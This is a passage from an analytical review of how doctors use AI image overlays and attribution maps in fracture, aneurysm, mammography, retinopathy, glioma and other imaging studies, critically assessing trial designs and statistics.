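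Sato and colleagues handled normal images differently, but their display also reveals the algorithm's answer. When the algorithm called a hip normal, the heat usually appeared away from the top of the thigh bone, where these fractures occur. A resident could therefore learn to infer the answer from the location of the heat. The 31 residents also knew how accurate the system was before they started, so they had good reason to follow it. After seeing the map, they raised their average accuracy from 84.7% to 91.2%, still below the 96.1% that the algorithm had achieved on its full test set.

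The data from the emergency departments don't provide the missing comparison. Over about four months, doctors used the system on 587 radiographs, 267 of which showed a hip fracture. The algorithm missed 24 fractures, while doctors using the system missed two. (These counts come from the paper's results and give the doctors a sensitivity of 99.25%, but the abstract reports 97%.) The doctors corrected the software's mistakes, but nobody recorded what they would have diagnosed without it. They also chose when to use it, and may have done so mostly when they were unsure.

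A prediction-only arm would have settled the matter cheaply, and researchers have since included one in studies of eye disease and brain tumours.

### What a misplaced patch means

If the wrist or aneurysm tool puts a patch on healthy bone or a healthy artery, the network has made a false finding. The doctor can look at the spot, see that nothing is wrong and reject the mark without knowing why the network made the mistake. She still has to check the rest of the scan.

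HeadXNet's specificity of 66.1% means that it put red marks on 19 of the 56 test scans without an aneurysm. With the overlay on screen, the clinicians wrongly reported an aneurysm on an average of only 1.4 of those 56 scans, slightly fewer than without it, so they must have dismissed nearly all the false marks.

They probably dismissed some correct marks too. On average they missed an aneurysm on 6.5 of the 59 scans that had one, but the network left only three of those scans unmarked. Some of the marks may have been in the wrong place, though. Park and colleagues counted a scan as positive if the network marked at least one voxel anywhere in it, so a red patch on the left would count as a success for an aneurysm on the right. The network's image-level sensitivity of 94.9% therefore doesn't show how often the red patch was on the aneurysm.

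In ordinary use, a much larger share of the marks would be false. Half the test scans contained an aneurysm, but Park and colleagues put the rate in the general population at 1–3%. At a rate of 2%, 20 of every 1,000 people would have an aneurysm. The network would mark about 19 of them and 332 of the 980 people without one, so roughly 95% of the marked scans would be false alarms. Aneurysms are probably more common among patients whose doctors order a CT angiogram, but readers would still spend far more time rejecting marks than they did in the study.

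If the hip tool's map highlights a patch of healthy bone, the classifier may have relied on something other than the fracture, and the map correctly shows this. Or the classifier may have relied on the fracture, and the map is inexact. The doctor can't tell these cases apart from the picture, so can't know whether to distrust the score or ignore the map.

During development in 2019, a radiologist compared the heatmaps with the fractures on the 49 test radiographs where the classifier had correctly found one. The heat was on the fracture in 47. In the other two, it was on the opposite hip in one and strongest over the iliac bone, the broad wing of the pelvis, in the other. Cheng and colleagues say it is difficult to explain why the network responded to the wrong site.

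The iliac patch could reflect a bad reason. Patients with a hip fracture in the team's dataset were 72 years old on average, and those without one were 45. Bone thins with age throughout the pelvis, so a classifier could raise its score for thin bone in the iliac wing, and a faithful map would then be red there. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the age difference might have biased the model. (They had removed the labels from the images, which at least rules out one easy shortcut.)

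The patch on the opposite hip is harder to interpret. Each cell in the network's last layer responds to parts of the image well outside its own square, so the network may have detected the difference between the two hips, as a radiologist does when comparing them, and encoded it in a cell over the intact one. That would be a reasonable way to find a fracture, but the map would look wrong because it would highlight the intact hip. The coarse grid can't explain the patch. The last layer of a DenseNet-121 has 16 × 16 cells at the image size used, so each cell covers about 2.5 cm of a radiograph 40 cm wide, and the hips are much farther apart than that. Averaging the gradients shouldn't be the cause either if the network had the usual DenseNet head.

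A doctor in an emergency department can't distinguish these explanations by looking. Covering the iliac wing or the intact hip and recalculating the score would help, but the paper reports no such test.

The classifier called 57 of the 100 test radiographs fractured, and eight of those were false alarms. In two others, the patient did have a fracture but the patch was misplaced, so the overlay highlighted the wrong place in ten images. A doctor who treated every patch on healthy bone as a false alarm would be right eight times and send two people home with a broken hip, unless she found the fracture herself. These numbers are small, and half the patients in the test set had fractures, but they show that a misplaced patch isn't enough reason to dismiss the classifier's score.

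In *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024) asked twelve UK radiographers who write diagnostic reports to look at X-rays of the arm, hand and shoulder, first with a Grad-CAM map from a ResNet-152 classifier and then with the classifier's diagnosis. The classifier's diagnosis matched the group's majority diagnosis on 26 of 30 examinations, but on the abnormal examinations the radiographers disagreed with the location the map highlighted 45.8% of the time.

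The radiographers' trust in the system followed their agreement with the map more closely than their agreement with the diagnosis. This would be sensible for an output overlay, but for a Grad-CAM map it may mean that they trusted a mostly correct classifier less because the map was inexact. Rainey and colleagues recommend more precise localisation, which would probably raise trust, but that trust would be better founded only if the map were also faithful to the model.

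A patch in the right place doesn't prove that the network recognised the fracture either. Cheng and colleagues took the 47 well-placed maps as evidence that it did, but they concede that the features it used are unknown. They suggest that it may have responded to the alignment of the thigh bone or swelling in the soft tissue. Those clues would often be useful, but they could fail for fractures that have not shifted or caused much swelling, and these are also the hardest for a doctor to see.

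### Studies and reviews since 2025

Both kinds of display are still in use. In May 2025 Rainey's group published *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a larger study of 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, whose responses date from 2021. It again used Grad-CAM on a ResNet-152 classifier. Each participant judged three examinations unaided, then with the map, then with the diagnosis and its percentage confidence. The classifier was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations in the pool, because the researchers wanted to see how people respond to a poor system.

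The feedback generally improved accuracy, but not when the AI was wrong or when students were looking at abnormal images. Trust fell during the study. The study improves on the hip study by showing the map first and collecting people's answers before they see an explicit diagnosis. But nobody saw the diagnosis without first seeing the map, so the study can't show what the map adds to the diagnosis.

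Yilmaz, Gem and colleagues' *An automated hip fracture detection, classification system on pelvic radiographs* (2025), from the same month, compares software with 35 clinicians. Such a comparison can show which is more accurate, but not whether a display helps the clinicians.

Some commercial fracture tools are also detectors. One is BoneView, which is built on the object-detection software Detectron 2. *Deep Learning in Scaphoid Fracture Detection and Healing Prediction*, a 2025 review, describes a test of BoneView on wrist radiographs from 637 patients. BoneView found 83% of the fractures, radiologists found 76% in their initial reports, and the two combined found 88%. The review calls the combination AI-assisted. But if the researchers only added the software's findings to finished reports, the 88% doesn't show how a radiologist would respond to a mark on the screen.

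The review also covers a network trained on outlines of fractures in the scaphoid, a small bone at the base of the thumb. The network was unusually good at finding fractures that doctors can't see on a radiograph. Its developers suggest that it learned subtler signs from outlines than it would have from boxes or image labels. If this hypothesis is right, location labels may improve the diagnosis as well as the overlay.

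*Advances in Artificial Intelligence for Wrist Joint Injury Diagnosis*, a review from July 2026, lists a 2021 wrist-fracture tool that uses Grad-CAM on two classifiers, with AUCs of 0.962 and 0.947. The review describes the maps as a way to "visualize and interpret fracture detection regions", a description that would better suit Lindsey and colleagues' heatmap.

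## Detector marks in mammography screening

The fracture and aneurysm studies tested readers on fixed sets of images, and often about half of the images showed a fracture or aneurysm. In routine breast screening, radiologists find cancer in only about five of every 1,000 women. Researchers have tested AI in this setting on hundreds of thousands of women, including in a large randomised trial. The software in that trial gave radiologists a risk score and an output overlay.

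### What radiologists saw in the MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) took place within Sweden's national screening programme, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard double reading or to reading supported by the commercial product Transpara 1.7.0.

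*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes Transpara's display. The software gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist reads examinations that score 1 to 9, and two read those that score 10. The software also marks suspicious regions and gives each a score from 1 to 98. In one published example, a red circle surrounds a 5 mm cancer with a regional score of 84.

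The software offers marks only on examinations that score 8 or more, to limit distraction. Among the first 80,000 women in the trial, 9,226 examinations in the AI group (23%) scored that high, and radiologists found cancer in 238 of them. The radiologists knew each examination's score from the start but read the images before turning on the marks. For the riskiest 1% of examinations, they were told to recall the woman for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

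The marks are output overlays. The developers' database included annotations of more than 10,000 cancers, based on biopsy results. Some annotations showed where a cancer was visible on an earlier mammogram but radiologists had missed it.

Researchers can check such marks directly against the anatomy. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* did this for 46 cancers that came to light after a negative screening examination. An AI model with the same 1-to-10 scale had marked the true site in 16 of them and the wrong site in 11. Judged by the examination score alone, all 27 would count as warnings, though in 11 cases the mark would have sent the radiologist to the wrong place. (These cancers were harder to find than most. When radiologists reviewed the 46 examinations, they classed only eight as false negatives and 19 as true negatives.)

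### More cancers from fewer readings

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues reported cancer detection and workload for the whole trial in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025). Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (2026). Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

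| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group's detection rate was 29% higher (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), with almost no increase in false positives. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

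The number of readings fell by 44.2%, essentially all because of the risk score. About 48,900 women in the AI group scored below 10 and so needed one reading instead of two, which almost exactly matches the total reduction of 48,444 readings. The marks can't have contributed to this reduction. The trial measured the number of readings, not the time they took, so it doesn't show how much time the radiologists saved.

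The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. Before the trial, the researchers had decided to accept a rate up to 20% higher, so the result met their standard for being no worse. It does not establish that AI reduced the rate, although the news site ecancer reported a 12% reduction.

The gain in sensitivity is statistically significant (p = 0.031), but it also needs some care. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The published rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, so the calculation is:

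With AI: 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%

Without AI: 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared during follow-up. Randomisation should have given the two groups similar numbers of tumours, so apart from chance, the remaining difference must come from cancers that would have surfaced after follow-up or never caused harm. Both kinds count equally towards sensitivity. Reassuringly, Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade in situ cancers, the kind that would most clearly suggest overdiagnosis.

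### Which part of the package helped

In the AI group, the score determined how many radiologists read each examination. The radiologists knew the score as they read, saw marks on suspicious regions, and had a special instruction for the riskiest examinations. The control group had none of these features, so the trial measures their combined effect.

The score may have changed how radiologists read, as well as how many of them read each examination. Lång and colleagues intended this effect on reading, expecting radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when they knew an examination was low-risk and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it was high-risk.

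Among the first 80,000 women, 238 of the 244 cancers in the AI group were in examinations that scored 8 or more, the only ones eligible for marks. This does not show that the marks helped, because a good risk score would place most cancers in that range even if the software drew no marks, and two radiologists read the examinations that contained 208 of the 238.

The radiologists used their own judgment when reviewing the software's results. They recalled 189 of the 490 examinations in the highest-risk category, despite the instruction to recall all but the obvious false alarms. Those 189 included 136 cancers, more than half of all the cancers found in the AI group.

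According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, radiologists in another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, could not see the AI's results, including any marks, during the first reading. Any examination above a set risk score went to a consensus conference, where radiologists discuss difficult cases together. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI plus one radiologist found 4% more cancers in that study than two radiologists did. So software can raise detection without marks at the first reading, although the radiologists at the conference had access to the AI's information. The difference between 4% and MASAI's 29% doesn't measure the value of marks, because the two studies used different software and workflows.

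A third arm in MASAI with the same scores and number of readers as the AI arm, but no marks, would have isolated the effect of the marks. An arm as large as each existing one would have required another 53,000 women.

The results also come from one version of the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that version 1.7 gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and version 2.1 to 93.5%. Both versions gave it to about 45% of interval cancers. A newer version than the one tested in MASAI might therefore do better.

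### PRAIM and its delayed alerts

The German PRAIM study, reported by Eisemann and colleagues, covered 461,818 women at 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Its software, Vara MG, tags the least suspicious examinations "normal" in the radiologist's worklist, without marking a location. For the most suspicious 1.5%, a "safety net" stays hidden while the radiologist reads. If she judges such an examination unsuspicious, an alert appears with a suggested location, and she has to accept or reject it.

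The location the software displays is probably an output overlay, since radiologists drew polygons on more than 200,000 images to train the model. Eisemann and colleagues explain how the model scores an examination, but not how the software derives that location.

The AI group had a detection rate of 6.7 per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was slightly lower, at 37.4 per 1,000 against 38.3. PRAIM was not randomised. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer for each examination, and some read the "normal" examinations with it and switched to their old software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer lacked features such as synchronised zoom.

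This left more of the suspicious examinations in the control group. The unadjusted detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, and the larger difference appears only after statistical adjustment for the radiologists who read each examination and for whether the AI had tagged it normal. The adjustment is sensible and held up in several checks, but it can't rule out other differences between the groups the way randomisation would.

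PRAIM does provide something that MASAI's totals can't, a count of what happened after a location appeared:

| Safety net in the AI group | Examinations |
|---|---|
| Met the threshold for an alert | 3,959 |
| Alert shown to a radiologist | 2,233 |
| Alert accepted | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled | 541 |
| Cancer diagnosed | 204 |

Eisemann and colleagues go too far in saying that screening would otherwise have missed these 204 cancers. Two radiologists read each examination independently, and the second might have flagged some of the cancers anyway. A radiologist who knows that an alert will follow a missed cancer may also read less carefully at first.

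The 204 cancers among 260,739 women amount to 0.8 per 1,000, and the adjusted difference between the groups was 1.0 per 1,000. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the safety net probably accounts for much of the gain. But the alert and the location always appeared together, so PRAIM doesn't show how many of the 204 cancers radiologists would have found with an alert alone, which would also have made them look again.

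Radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts, slightly more than they accepted. Some of these may have been missed cancers, which only later follow-up can reveal.

### Heatmaps that no software made

One mammography study did include a prediction-only arm. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) ran an online pilot in which 92 radiologists each read 15 mammograms. The radiologists rated each breast on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, making 2,760 decisions in all.

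One group could see only an AI-suggested rating. A second could also open a heatmap, and a third could open both the heatmap and a bar chart of factors such as lesion shape and patient age. Four more groups had all of this information, and three of them first watched videos that presented AI positively, negatively or both.

A senior radiologist drew the experiment's heatmaps by hand, using red for a high probability of malignant tissue, yellow for a low probability and green where none was expected. The researchers also invented the 30 AI suggestions, deliberately made eight of them wrong, and told participants that a real AI was supporting them. The paper introduces heatmaps as highlighting the areas on which an algorithm bases its findings, which describes an attribution map but not these drawings.

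No model was involved in producing the heatmaps, so they were neither detector output nor attribution maps, and they can't be judged as faithful or unfaithful to a model. Their colours do show where cancer is likely, as an output overlay would. MASAI treats a red circle with that meaning as support for detection, whereas the pilot treats a red area with that meaning as an explanation. A review that classified studies by these labels could put two similar-looking displays in different categories and could mistake a drawing for a test of real software.

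The radiologists' errors did not differ significantly between the three explanation groups. Overall, they rated 78% of breasts correctly when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. Some of that gap could exist because the cases with wrong suggestions were harder, which can't be ruled out because no group read without suggestions.

The radiologists opened the heatmaps in 83% of the cases where they could, most often before looking at the AI suggestion. But the pilot had 92 people across seven groups, about 13 per group if the groups were equal, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. More than half the participants read fewer than ten mammograms a week, while most of MASAI's radiologists read over 5,000 a year.

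The result is weak evidence that a plausible picture of where the cancer might be does little to stop radiologists from following a wrong suggestion. It can't show whether a real attribution map would help, because the researchers supplied the wrong suggestions, so there was no faulty reasoning for a map to reveal.

### Prospective evidence for each kind of display

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit for software that flags findings in breast screening and colonoscopy, both of which have randomised trials. MASAI supports using detector marks together with a risk score as part of a workflow. PRAIM gives weaker support for delayed alerts that show a location, and ScreenTrustCAD tested a score.

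None of these three studies tested an attribution map, so their results can't serve as evidence for attribution maps, though others may have run a prospective trial of one with patients. A company might sell a classifier that gives each mammogram a risk score and adds a Grad-CAM patch. If the score were as accurate as Transpara's, MASAI would give a hospital some reason to expect a similar reduction in readings, but no reason to expect the patch to help anyone find a cancer.

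In November 2026, England launched a trial that aims to include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). A trial of that size could measure the effect of marks separately from that of the AI's score, but only if some radiologists see the score without the marks.

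## What an attribution map adds to a prediction in retinopathy and glioma

Unlike MASAI and the hip fracture study, one study of diabetic eye disease and one of brain tumours compared how well doctors read images unaided, with a classifier's prediction, and with the same prediction plus an attribution map. In both studies, the prediction produced most of the improvement, and the map added about one percentage point.

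### Grading diabetic retinopathy

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels at the back of the eye, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. Doctors screen for it by photographing the retina and grading each photograph on a five-step scale from no retinopathy to the most severe form. Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019), in *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading*, tested whether a deep-learning model helps doctors grade these photographs. Ten ophthalmologists read 1,796 photographs from 1,612 patients with diabetes under three conditions: unaided, with the model's predicted grades, and with the grades plus a heatmap.

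The model grades the whole photograph. The heatmap is an attribution map made with integrated gradients, which divides a classifier's score among the pixels. The grades-only condition therefore tests the prediction without an attribution map.

*Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading*, an abstract of what seems to be an earlier version of the study, reports that the photographs were representative of people who attend diabetic screening and that three retina specialists decided the correct grade for each. Nale (2018), who reported on the early version from a conference, describes doctors reading the images under one of the three conditions. If no doctor saw the same image under two conditions, memory can't explain the differences between the conditions.

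According to the trade site Ophthalmology 360, unaided ophthalmologists had a sensitivity of 79% for retinopathy that was moderate or worse. This rose to 88% with the predicted grades and 89% with the heatmap as well. The heatmap therefore added about one point, but because the percentages are rounded, the true gain could be anywhere between almost nothing and almost two points. In most cases, grades alone worked as well as grades plus heatmap.

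In the heatmap arm, accuracy improved for eyes with retinopathy but fell for eyes without it, which the average doesn't show. Specificity still stayed high in all three arms, because grading a healthy eye as mildly diseased counts as an error on the five-step scale but not as a false alarm for moderate disease. Such errors matter in screening, because most people who attend have no retinopathy.

One possible reason for the errors is that a bright patch on a healthy retina can lead a doctor to see disease there. As with Grad-CAM, software that rescales each map to its own maximum will show a bright patch even when the model's score is very low.

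Doctors in the study were more accurate and confident with the heatmap than when reading unaided, but doctors who saw only the predicted grades improved almost as much. The result therefore gives little support for adding the heatmap. Google Research's *Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models* presented the study as showing that explanations can raise doctors' accuracy and confidence, a claim the result supports well only if "explanations" includes the predicted grades.

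With the assistance as a whole, retina specialists were more accurate than either unaided readers or the model alone, so they were not just copying the model. The assistance also made doctors more confident and slower. Nale gives the extra time as 10 to 30 seconds per image, or about 17 to 50 minutes per 100 photographs. Reading times fell during the experiment, most sharply with the heatmap, so part of the extra time probably came from unfamiliarity.

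### Grading gliomas

Gliomas are tumours that grow from the brain's supporting cells, and their grade describes how aggressive they are. In *Evaluating the clinical utility of artificial intelligence assistance*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024) asked 35 neurosurgeons to grade gliomas on 25 MRI scans each. The classifier that assisted them was 88.0% accurate. Its attribution maps came from SmoothGrad, which the team chose from 16 methods because it seemed the most faithful to the model. That selection process makes it harder to blame a disappointing result on a careless choice of method.

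The neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and the map. The total gain splits as follows:

88.5 − 82.5 = (87.7 − 82.5) + (88.5 − 87.7)

6.0 = 5.2 + 0.8

The map accounts for 0.8 points of the 6.0-point gain, or 13%. The 5.2 points from the prediction were statistically significant (p = 0.002), but the 0.8 points from the map were not (p = 0.35).

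A rough calculation from the p-value gives a 95% confidence interval for the map's effect from a loss of about one point to a gain of about 2.5 points. The map may therefore have a small benefit, though probably not one as large as the benefit of the prediction.

The average also combines helpful and harmful changes. Of the decisions that neurosurgeons changed because of the explanation, 31% were changed to the wrong answer, which offset nearly half of the benefit from the helpful changes.

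When the neurosurgeons saw the model's prediction, their accuracy rose almost exactly to the model's. Jin and colleagues found that the neurosurgeons changed their answers only when the prediction differed from them, so their decisions became more like the model's. To do better than the model, they would have needed to recognise which of its predictions were wrong. Jin and colleagues think the map didn't help with this because it showed where the evidence was without naming a clinical feature or giving a reason.

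### A lung CT study with a larger gain

A more recent study seems to show that maps help a great deal. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (Nady, Salem and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists classified 912 CT images as cancer or non-cancer, first without Grad-CAM and then with it. With Grad-CAM, their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they read about 25% faster.

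| Study | Measure | Unaided | Prediction only | With map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sayres and colleagues | Sensitivity for moderate or worse retinopathy | 79% | 88% | 89% |
| Jin and colleagues | Accuracy in grading glioma | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Nady and colleagues | Accuracy in classifying lung CT images | 96.7% | Not tested | 99.9% |

The empty place in the last row is the main problem. The model got 905 of the 912 held-out test images right (99.2%), and these were apparently the same images that the radiologists read. As in the hip fracture study, copying the model's prediction could explain most of the improvement. The paper doesn't report whether the screen showed the prediction, but a hot spot over a nodule may have been enough to reveal it.

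All three radiologists first read the images without the map, and the paper mentions no washout period, so some of the gain in accuracy and speed could come from having seen the images before.

The study is smaller than it looks from the number of images, because the test set came from only 24 patients, with 38 images each, and all of a patient's images had the same label. A rise of 3.2 points is about 29 images per radiologist, so a radiologist could gain that much by changing her mind about a single patient. Nady and colleagues report no significance test for the radiologists' improvement.

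Still, the map may have helped. It matched the radiologists' outlines of the lesions with an average intersection over union of 0.72, and its hottest point was inside the lesion 91% of the time. Those results are much better than Grad-CAM's on the chest radiographs in Saporta and colleagues' study. A map that accurate could direct a radiologist to a small nodule she had overlooked, much as a detector's mark does, if it also landed on lesions in other hospitals' scans. Nobody knows whether it would, because Nady and colleagues used a single dataset.

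### Confidence and attention area on the same screen

Researchers can also look for the map's effect by keeping everything on the screen and analysing when doctors follow the software. Wiratchawa, Wanna and colleagues (2025), in *AISIM*, did this with BiTNet, a tool that classifies ultrasound images of the liver, bile ducts and nearby organs as normal or as showing one of 14 abnormalities. The screen shows BiTNet's suggested diagnosis, the three most likely diagnoses, a confidence percentage, the predicted viewing angle, and a Grad-CAM map called the "AI attention area".

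Eleven doctors at a Thai hospital diagnosed 150 images with and without the tool, with four weeks between sessions. Five started without it and six with it. With the tool, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 3.3 times as high. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so a doctor who was right 60% of the time would rise to about 83%. No arm used the tool without the map, so this is the effect of the whole screen.

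To separate the parts, Wiratchawa and colleagues modelled whether doctors agreed with the tool's suggestion in each reading they made with it. They called an attention area correct if its intersection over union with the true region was above 0.80, and incorrect if it was below 0.20.

| Comparison | Odds ratio for agreeing with the AI | Published 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence (above 50%) against low | 2.93 | 2.27 to 3.78 |
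| Correct attention area against incorrect | 12.98 | 2.91 to 3.78 |
| Attention area in between against incorrect | 1.45 | 1.02 to 2.06 |
| Correct viewing angle against incorrect | 1.35 | 1.08 to 1.69 |

The interval for a correct attention area can't be right, because it doesn't contain the estimate of 12.98. Its upper end matches the one for confidence, so it may have been copied by mistake. If the lower end is correct, the usual method would put the upper end at about 58. The effect could then be anything from similar to that of confidence to many times larger.

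Wiratchawa and colleagues conclude that confidence had the greatest influence, because it had the smallest p-value. But a p-value measures the strength of the evidence for an effect, not its size. A correct attention area had a larger estimated effect than confidence, so it is unclear from the data which mattered more.

A more basic problem is that the researchers didn't vary the map or the confidence independently of the image. Suppose an ultrasound image shows an obvious gallstone. The software highlights the right place and gives the right answer with high confidence. The doctor also recognises the gallstone, so she would have agreed with the software without the map. Across many images, doctors would therefore agree more often when the map was accurate, even if none of them looked at it. The doctors' unaided readings of the same images could have shown how often they would have agreed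 anyway, but the researchers didn't use those readings in their analysis of the screen's parts.

Agreeing with the software is also good only when the software is right. When its top suggestion was wrong, doctors' odds of giving that same wrong answer were 3.9 times as high with the tool as without it. The map was on the screen and didn't prevent this. No arm of the study used the tool without the map, so it is unclear whether the map made the problem better or worse.

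The map may not explain the diagnosis that the doctors saw. BiTNet's diagnosis comes from a random forest, a collection of decision trees that the developers attached to the network's last pooling layer. Grad-CAM needs gradients, which an ordinary random forest doesn't provide, so the map presumably reflects the network's own score. The network's top-scoring diagnosis could differ from the forest's.

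### Whether doctors like the maps

Doctors can like an attribution map without reading images more accurately with it. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, found that studies link attribution methods to favorable opinions among clinicians more often than to better decisions. With BiTNet, nine of the 11 doctors said in interviews that the AI increased their confidence, which could be true even if they also followed it when it was wrong.

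Opinions of a map can also be poor when the model is accurate. *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that was 94.8% accurate in cross-validation on MRI scans of patients with a group of inherited muscle diseases. The classifier's map shows how much weight the network gives each part of the image when it combines features from two smaller networks. The network was trained on labels for whole images, so the map is evidence about the classifier, not a trained prediction of where the diseased muscle is.

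Seven radiologists rated five of these maps. None agreed that the maps avoided irrelevant or misleading areas. Five radiologists said they distrusted the model, and the other two tended to distrust it. Some found individual maps "quite meaningful" or "fairly useful", but most complained that the highlighted areas were too broad or in the wrong place.

Their doubts about the maps were reasonable. Abbaspour Onari and colleagues blurred each image in steps, starting with either the hottest or the coldest areas on the map, and compared how far the model's confidence fell. If the maps had identified what the model relied on, blurring the hottest areas first should have lowered the model's confidence much more. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average difference was only 0.002.

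The distrust of the model is harder to justify, since the maps gave little information about how the model worked or how often it was right. The radiographers in Rainey and colleagues' study similarly trusted a mostly correct classifier less when they disagreed with its map. Neither study's ratings show how removing the map would affect diagnoses. The myopathy study didn't ask the radiologists to diagnose patients with and without the map.

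The radiologists also disagreed about where the disease was. For one map, 80% of the heat lay inside a senior radiologist's outline, but when the seven participants outlined the same image, the share ranged from 0% to 84%. Whether a map is rated inaccurate can therefore depend as much on the rater as on the map.

### A heatmap trained on experts' eye movements

Li, Freeman and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Annotator*, tested a heatmap that fits neither category neatly. It appears on cross-sectional scans of the retina and comes from a vision transformer that classifies each eye as normal or as having wet age-related macular degeneration, in which abnormal blood vessels leak fluid under the retina. Eight retina specialists had read some of the scans while a camera tracked their eyes. The team then trained the network to reduce two errors at once:

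loss = classification error + α × mismatch between the network's attention and the experts' gaze

A larger α pulls the network's attention closer to the places where experts looked. In the best single-image version, α was 0.05.

The heatmap is therefore a kind of trained output, but it wasn't trained on outlines of disease. A red area without a lesion isn't necessarily an error, as it would be for a detector, because specialists also look at healthy tissue to rule out disease. The heatmap also differs from an ordinary attribution map because the developers trained the network where to direct its attention. It most resembles the attribution map of the CT classifier, whose developers trained its attribution towards allowed regions. Results for the heatmap can't be credited to Grad-CAM or to a lesion detector.

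Ten ophthalmology residents each read 15 eyes without help, then 15 with a heatmap, then 15 more without help. They saw no predicted diagnosis, so the study tested the map without the prediction. Accuracy was 92.7% before the heatmap, 88.7% with it and 90.4% afterwards. The initial drop was about six of 150 diagnoses and wasn't statistically significant, but there is no sign of a benefit.

The residents usually formed an opinion first and then switched the heatmap on to check it. After the heatmap was removed, they read 28% faster than at the start. Li and colleagues suggest that the residents had learned where to look, but acknowledge that practice could also explain the change because everyone did the three blocks in the same order. The eye-tracking data count against the first explanation, because the residents' gaze matched the model's highlighted areas less well during the heatmap block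 than before it, and even less well afterwards.

Eight residents, three of them from the first experiment, later used the heatmap together with a draft comment written by a language model. The draft listed signs of disease that fitted the model's diagnosis, so it largely revealed that diagnosis. The residents' accuracy rose from 83.3% to 93.3%, but with so few residents this could be chance (p = 0.094). In a separate test, four residents who had only the draft improved from 83.3% to 91.7%. The groups are too small and too different to estimate the heatmap's effect by subtracting one gain from the other, but the results give no reason to think the heatmap contributed much.

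The clearest result was that residents with both kinds of help made 40% more correct diagnoses per minute. Li and colleagues credit the combination of the two, but the timings suggest that the draft text alone can account for the time saved. The residents spent 3.9 seconds less on each eye overall and 4.8 seconds less editing comments. They took slightly longer to settle on a diagnosis, 13.3 seconds instead of 10.8.

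The residents' average rating for whether they wanted to keep the guidance was 4.0, the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 7. They liked the draft text, and several used the heatmap to check it. But many found the heatmap too diffuse and wanted two or three precise spots, each with a reason. One resident had already noticed that the highlighted area looked abnormal and complained that "just telling me where to look isn't enough".

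## Whether attribution maps show that a model is wrong

In the retinopathy and glioma studies, adding attribution maps to the prediction improved doctors' performance by about one percentage point. But a faithful map could still be useful by revealing that a classifier reached its score from bad evidence, so that a developer can repair the model or a doctor can ignore the score.

The bad evidence is often a shortcut, a feature that accompanies the disease in the training images but has no medical connection with it. The Mount Sinai markers are one example. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites a hip fracture classifier that relied on another, the type of scanner. Test images from the same hospitals usually contain the same shortcut, so the model does well on them.

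### Developers looking for shortcuts

The best case for attribution maps comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, when many researchers reported classifiers that accurately recognised the disease on chest radiographs. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, showed that such classifiers relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease. This was almost inevitable because training images with COVID-19 often came from one source and those without it from another, so a classifier could use any difference between the sources to tell them apart.

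The team first tested the models on new datasets, where accuracy fell, showing that something was wrong but not what it was. Saliency maps then suggested possible causes. According to the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), the maps tended to highlight the letters that mark left and right, the corners of the image and the diaphragm, sometimes along with the lungs and sometimes instead of them.

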